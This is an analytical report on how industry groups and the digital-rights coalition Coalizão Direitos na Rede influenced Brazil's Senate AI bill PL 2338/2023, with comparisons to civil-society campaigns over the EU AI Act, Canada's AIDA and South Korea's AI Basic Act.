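In November 2023 the Coalizão pela Inovação & Responsabilidade em Inteligência Artificial, an alliance of technology and business associations, sent senators an open letter with eight requests. It wanted more time, regulation by sector and a text that drew on PL 21/2020, the Chamber's earlier list of principles. As an example of regulation by sector, it cited civil aviation, where the regulator had already issued more than 4,000 rules and, in the alliance's view, was best placed to supervise AI.

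The table compares the main business demands with the outcome in the Senate. Some of these demands appear only as senators' amendments, so their origin is uncertain.

| Demand | Who made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| More time for debate | Technology associations | Five extensions of the committee |
| PL 21/2020 as a model | Technology associations | Refused |
| Regulation by sector, without fixed risk categories | Technology associations | Sector regulators lead, but the risk categories stayed |
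| Rules for the use of AI, not its development | CNI and technology companies | Partly met: research and testing before market release are exempt, except tests in real conditions |
| A closed list of high-risk uses | CNI and technology companies | Refused, but regulators must justify additions |
| Lighter assessment duties | Several senators | Largely met |
| Recommender systems off the high-risk list | Three senators; platforms lobbied for it | Met |
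| Weaker worker protections | CNI | Largely met |
| Use of online content for AI training without payment | Technology companies | Refused |
| Seats for business confederations in the SIA | An amendment | Refused |
| Narrower duties for general-purpose and generative AI | Four amendments | Refused |

Many of the concessions came in the version Gomes presented on 28 November. According to the Senado Federal transcript, he told the committee that preliminary risk assessments would become a voluntary good practice. He also removed large-scale use as a criterion for high risk and dropped a requirement for companies to appoint an AI governance officer. Projects that were in the public interest or served industrial or research policy could qualify for simpler rules.

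Another amendment shows how hard it can be to measure these gains. In *Emenda ao Substitutivo ao PL 2338, de 2023*, Senator Vanderlan Cardoso proposed that a system should count as high-risk only if it alone determined a decision. He compared AI to a blade, which needs strict rules as a surgeon's scalpel but not as scissors for cutting labels. Under this exemption, companies could have avoided many duties by having an employee approve each automated decision. Gomes accepted the amendment "in part" but did not explain which part when he presented the new text.

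Industry's most significant defeat on the structure of the bill was its failure to secure a closed list of high-risk uses. A closed list would have limited the high-risk category to uses named in the law, leaving regulators no way to respond to new dangers. Gomes defended the open list partly on business grounds, arguing that a closed one would give companies in unlisted sectors an unfair advantage from equally risky systems. CDR had welcomed the option to update the list, but the government wanted it too, so the coalition's share in this result is uncertain.

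Gomes thanked both the CNI and CDR in the same speech, so his thanks do not show which had more influence. The other evidence is stronger for industry than for CDR. Several provisions that CDR supported were removed soon after business groups attacked them, and lobbying had already helped delay the committee's vote. Zanatta, whose organisation was on the opposing side, also told Núcleo that the CNI had "significant influence" on the bill.

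### The government's changing position

For most of 2024 the government quietly supported Gomes's work, according to Valente and Martins. The alliance was unusual because Gomes belonged to the main opposition party and had been prominent in Bolsonaro's government. Valente and Martins wrote that the government's position changed in late November, when economic ministries and the industry ministry joined the talks. Government negotiators then began to support wider exemptions and a closed high-risk list.

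Both authors campaigned for a stronger bill, so their account is not neutral. But the industry ministry, MDIC, confirmed to Núcleo that it had met the CNI and other groups about the bill, and argued that investors needed more legal certainty. The ministry also said the Senate had not fully accepted the CNI's proposals. Núcleo reported that Gomes rejected proposals from the ministry itself.

The government adopted only part of industry's position. It still officially held that regulators should be able to add uses to the high-risk category, and the Senate text lets them. Zanatta said the government had prolonged the negotiations by insisting that information integrity stay somewhere in the bill. The deal of 5 December reflected both pressures, keeping information integrity as a principle but removing the recommender clause and related duties.

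Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, called one of the deleted provisions "somewhat confusing" and said its removal did not harm the principle. He also told the committee that two of Marcos Rogério's amendments, including the one on separate platform laws, needed more debate in the full Senate. The recommender clause was not restored. The government appears to have accepted the clause's removal in exchange for a quick vote, which makes it partly responsible for the coalition's defeat.

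Since then, the government's main formal step has been the December 2025 companion bill to create the SIA. The bill suggests that the government still wants a national oversight system, but gives little indication of whether it would support stronger limits on surveillance or platforms.

### The contest in the Chamber

After the Senate vote, Guedes said that the text guaranteed a minimum of safety and that the Chamber should consider new amendments. CDR could therefore treat its losses as temporary, but the Chamber could also weaken what the coalition had won.

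One difficulty in the Chamber has been access. In the Senate, Guedes spoke at the July 2024 hearing after Senator Alessandro Vieira asked the committee to add names to the list of speakers. On 10 December 2025, a year after the Senate vote, 49 organisations signed a letter asking for access to Ribeiro's report in the Chamber. CDR had proposed precise changes to the Senate text, but campaigners could hardly do the same for a draft they had not seen.

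Facial recognition may become a bigger loss. In late November 2025, Ribeiro said the Senate's rules on the technology were too restrictive, according to Folha de S.Paulo (14 December 2025). If his report on the bill follows that view, the Chamber would move further from the ban CDR wanted. His remark is the clearest sign so far of who might push for wider police use, but it came a year after the Senate vote and cannot explain Gomes's 2024 drafts.

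Deputies also have to reconcile the 37 other proposals that the Chamber had attached to PL 2338 by 1 October 2026, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Congress was considering separate bills on AI governance in the public sector and on using AI to monitor men who abuse women. These bills could advance CDR's demands on public-sector transparency or expand the surveillance it opposes.

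Delay hurts the coalition even if the text stays the same. Startupi noted in July that companies faced a regulatory vacuum while the bill was stalled, though the electoral court's requirements for the 2026 elections applied immediately. None of the bill's bans, assessments or rights takes effect until Congress passes a general law, so opponents of regulation can benefit from the delay without winning another amendment.

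## Comparison with the EU AI Act and with campaigns elsewhere

The Senate text would protect people better than the EU AI Act on crime prediction and individual rights. The EU Act is stronger on police facial recognition and emotion recognition, and a separate EU law covers recommender systems. Brazil's impact assessment rules would apply to more organisations but be less demanding. European campaigners lost on several of the same issues as CDR, so governments' firm defence of police powers may explain the coalition's defeats better than its tactics do.

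*Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (Park, 2023) describes the Brazilian, Canadian and South Korean bills as modelled on the EU Act. Brazil's bill resembles the Act fairly loosely. An early version of ITS Rio's *Matriz comparada de obrigações*, which apparently used a draft older than the Senate text, found Brazilian parallels for only 13 of 39 EU obligations. In *Complementação de Voto*, the report that accompanied the draft of 28 November 2024, Gomes presented that draft as a move away from Europe's precautionary approach.

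### Six points of comparison

The EU Act's bans have applied since February 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" that would delay these duties, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and policing. The table uses the EU Act as adopted in 2024, without any later omnibus amendments.

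| Issue | Senate text | EU AI Act | Stronger protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime prediction | Ban on predictions from traits or past behaviour (art. 13, I, c) | Ban only on predictions based solely on profiling or personality (art. 5(1)(d)) | Brazil, despite a conflict with art. 14, X |
| Live remote biometric identification | Ban with four exceptions (art. 13, IV) | Ban on police use with three narrower exceptions (art. 5(1)(h)) | EU against police; Brazil against private users |
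| Emotion recognition | High risk (art. 14, XI) | Ban at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions (art. 5(1)(f)) | EU |
| Recommender systems | Not high risk; other laws must regulate content (art. 77) | Not high risk; the Digital Services Act applies | EU, through the other law |
| Individual rights | Explanation, contestation and human review (art. 6) | Explanation and complaint (arts. 85–86) | Brazil |
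| Impact assessments | Required for high-risk systems, without a minimum method (art. 25) | Required of some users, with set contents (art. 27) | Brazil on coverage; EU on content |

Under the EU Act, police can still use software that predicts offending from a person's profile if it also relies on other evidence about that person. The Senate ban has no such exception, and it covers groups as well as individuals. But the text contradicts itself. According to *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA*, Coalizão Direitos na Rede's series of briefings for deputies, item X of Article 14 classes systems that predict offences from profiles of individuals as high-risk, and therefore allows them. Police could rely on that item to keep using software that Article 13 appears to ban. The coalition has asked the Chamber to delete the item.

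The Senate's bans also cover developing a system, as CDR had requested in May 2024. The EU bans cover sale and use but not development as such.

The EU AI Act lets police use live remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A judge or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. National law must also permit the practice.

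The Senate text is looser than the EU AI Act. Only one of its four exceptions explicitly requires prior court approval, and for crimes in progress, police need only inform a judge immediately. The two-year sentence threshold is about half the EU's. CDR also objects that the bill does not state which risk category the permitted uses fall into. The November 2024 draft did require an impact assessment before public bodies used biometric identification, so if that clause survived, the gap is smaller than CDR suggests.

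The Senate text is stricter than the EU AI Act on private users. Its ban applies to anyone who runs live identification in a public space, including a shopping centre, whereas the EU ban applies only to law enforcement. CDR's proposed rewording would remove the exceptions but limit the ban to public security. Read literally, this would end the ban on private use.

The EU AI Act bans schools from using AI to infer pupils' emotions from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons. The Senate text would allow the monitoring that CDR criticised in Paraná's schools, subject to the duties for high-risk systems. Outside work and education, the two texts are closer, because the EU Act also treats emotion recognition as high-risk.

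Neither the bill nor the EU AI Act lists recommender systems as high-risk. But under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms must disclose the main criteria behind their recommendations and any options users have to change them. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Brazil has no equivalent general law, and Article 77 of the bill would prevent regulators from using it to fill the gap. CGI.br, Brazil's internet steering committee, which includes members from government, business and civil society, has recommended deleting Article 77.

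**Individual rights.** Article 86 of the EU Act gives people a right to an explanation when someone uses a high-risk system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Senate text doesn't require such effects, because Gomes removed a similar threshold in November 2024. It also gives people rights to contest a result and to have a person review it. ITS Rio's *Matriz comparada de obrigações* (2025) lists the Senate text's duties to explain and to handle challenges as applying to developers, distributors and deployers, while Article 86 applies only to deployers.

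The difference is smaller once data protection law is included. Europeans already have a right to human intervention in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Brazil's LGPD provides for a review but doesn't require a person to do it, so the bill would add more in Brazil than the same clause would in Europe.

A loophole in Article 8 of the Senate text waives human supervision if it is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The company must then use effective alternatives. The EU Act has no general waiver of this kind. In a 2025 briefing, Coalizão Direitos na Rede argued that systems nobody can supervise should stay off the market.

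Brazil's bill would require impact assessments from developers or deployers of high-risk systems in the public and private sectors. The EU AI Act requires them mainly from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance.

The EU Act specifies what an assessment must contain, including the people likely to be affected, human oversight arrangements and the response if something goes wrong. Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) warns that the Senate text leaves the method largely to sector regulators, so enforcement could start late and at different times in different industries. It proposes four minimum stages (preparation, identifying risks, mitigation and monitoring) and a right for affected groups to take part.

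Brazil's duty also depends on companies knowing that their systems are high-risk, yet Article 12 makes the preliminary assessment optional. CGI.br calls this contradictory in a law based on risk. Under the EU Act, a provider that thinks a system on the high-risk list should be exempt must document its reasons before selling the system.

### The European campaign

In November 2021, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights organisations, and more than 100 allies published joint demands for the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed seven months earlier. On 14 June 2023, the European Parliament adopted much of what they had asked for. It then had to agree a final text with the Council, which represents national governments, and they reached a deal in December 2023.

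| Issue | EDRi and allies' demand | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification in public | Full ban | Full ban on live use | Ban on live police use, with exceptions |
| Crime prediction | Ban | Ban, including predictions from location or past offences | Ban only if based solely on profiling or personality |
| Emotion recognition | Ban | Ban in policing, border control, work and education | Ban in work and education |
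| Impact assessments | All users of high-risk systems | Users of nearly all high-risk systems | Public bodies and some private users |
| Individual remedies | Rights for affected people | Explanation and complaint | Both kept |
| Recommender systems | Not a main demand | High risk on the largest social media platforms | Dropped |

The last row closely parallels the Brazilian loss, and in both cases the main digital-rights coalition does not seem to have started the effort. The reasons may have differed, because European negotiators could point to the Digital Services Act, which already covered the largest platforms, while Brazil had no comparable law when its senators removed the clause.

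By the standard applied to CDR, EDRi is a possible source of the Parliament's bans, but its influence is hard to separate from that of its allies. The Commission's proposal had not banned crime prediction or emotion recognition, so the Parliament moved towards the campaign's position. But in June 2021 the EU's data protection authorities had already called for bans on facial recognition in public spaces and most emotion recognition. That October, a month before the joint demands, the Parliament itself opposed predictive policing and police facial recognition in a non-binding resolution. EDRi members may have influenced that resolution too, since they had been campaigning against biometric surveillance since 2020.

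The final negotiations give clearer evidence that governments could block the campaign. They wanted police to keep more powers, and the Parliament gave up most of its full ban on live identification. EDRi kept some gains on individual remedies and emotion recognition, but its greatest losses were on policing, migration and national security.

### Canada

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was part of Bill C-27, a wider privacy bill that the government introduced in June 2022 without first holding a public consultation on AIDA. Civil-society groups and academics objected that AIDA left the definition of "high-impact" systems to later regulations and did not cover most government uses of AI. They also wanted a regulator independent of the industry ministry, which had drafted the bill and was responsible for promoting the sector.

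In open letters in 2023 and 2024, dozens of organisations and experts asked the Canadian government to withdraw AIDA and start again with a proper consultation. The industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, instead proposed amendments in late 2023. These listed seven classes of high-impact systems, including systems for moderating and ranking content on online platforms. The list addressed one of the main complaints, the lack of a clear definition of "high-impact", but businesses had also wanted a clearer definition, so the change is only modest evidence of civil-society influence.

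AIDA lapsed on 6 January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued after Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced plans to resign. The immediate cause was a political crisis unrelated to AI, though critics' objections may have slowed the bill in committee, as disputes over the privacy provisions did. The critics had wanted the bill withdrawn, but they did not get the new consultation or the stronger law they had also campaigned for.

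### South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, about two weeks after the Brazilian Senate vote, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. Groups including People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, the digital-rights network Jinbonet and the lawyers' association Minbyun had asked for mandatory human-rights assessments, remedies for people harmed by AI, stronger penalties and bans on the most dangerous uses.

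They lost on most of these points. The Act has no list of banned uses. It classifies biometric analysis in criminal investigations as "high-impact", so police can use it, subject to extra duties. Companies with high-impact systems need only try to assess their effects on fundamental rights. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. The Act does give affected people a limited right to an explanation, as far as is technically and reasonably possible.

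The campaign's best claim to influence is that it helped block a proposal. A 2023 version of the bill would have established a principle of allowing AI products first and regulating them later. Civil-society groups and the National Human Rights Commission, a state body, opposed the principle, and it does not appear in the final Act. This meets the basic test for prevention, but the Commission's official opinion may have influenced legislators more than the groups' statements did.

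### Conditions for influence

The most useful research would compare what groups asked for with successive drafts in many countries. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke et al.) covers 135 countries and jurisdictions and includes indicators of civil-society engagement, but it measures national governance rather than the effect of campaigns on particular clauses. Its data do show that a binding Brazilian law would be unusual for the Global South, where 22% of the policy areas with an active framework had binding rules, compared with 58% in the Global North. The EU AI Act alone accounts for about two-thirds of the enforceable protections gained since the index's first edition.

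**Access to drafters.** Comparing Canada and Brazil suggests that early access helps. Canadian groups first saw AIDA when it was already a government bill, and many concluded that it could not be fixed. In Brazil, people close to CDR had a say before there was a bill, and the coalition could then support the text and ask for specific changes. Early access is not essential, though, since EDRi's allies in the European Parliament made major changes after the Commission published its proposal.

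Campaigners in the EU had an ally in the European Parliament, which turned their demands into a formal negotiating position that governments could not ignore. The Brazilian Senate played a similar but weaker role, because Gomes also needed votes from parties that opposed stricter rules. South Korean groups had support from the human-rights commission, which could advise on the bill but not vote on it.

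For this reason, the Parliament's 2023 position is a fairer comparison for the Senate text than the final EU Act, since both are one chamber's version from before the final negotiations. CDR's results look weaker on that comparison, because the Parliament went further than the Senate on police facial recognition, emotion recognition and recommender systems. The Senate text could lose protections in the Chamber, as the Parliament's position did in talks with the Council.

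European precedents helped CDR make its case, but legislators can borrow from them selectively. South Korea adopted the idea of extra duties for risky systems without the EU's bans. Gomes kept much of the European structure while telling senators that the bill was moving away from the EU model.

All four texts exempt at least some defence or national security uses. The Senate text, as quoted by Data Privacy Brasil, excludes systems developed and used solely for national defence, so CDR's probable gain on autonomous weapons wouldn't restrain the armed forces when they use those systems. The EU and Brazil both began with strong opposition to police use of facial recognition and ended with exceptions to the restrictions on it. In Brazil, Senator Mecias de Jesus tried to delete the restriction, but Gomes refused, citing the technology's errors against marginalised groups, an argument CDR had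 also made. Campaigners could win limits on surveillance, but none of the four campaigns secured a complete ban on police use of live facial recognition.

Four cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most. Several conditions occurred together, and the campaigns were not independent, because groups and legislators in the other three countries were watching the EU. The outcomes also differ in kind, since the EU and Korean Acts are law, AIDA never reached a final vote, and Brazil's bill may still change. The comparison therefore supports only limited conclusions about CDR. Its losses on policing fit a wider pattern, but the Senate's broader ban on crime prediction is harder to explain as simply a copy of the final EU text.
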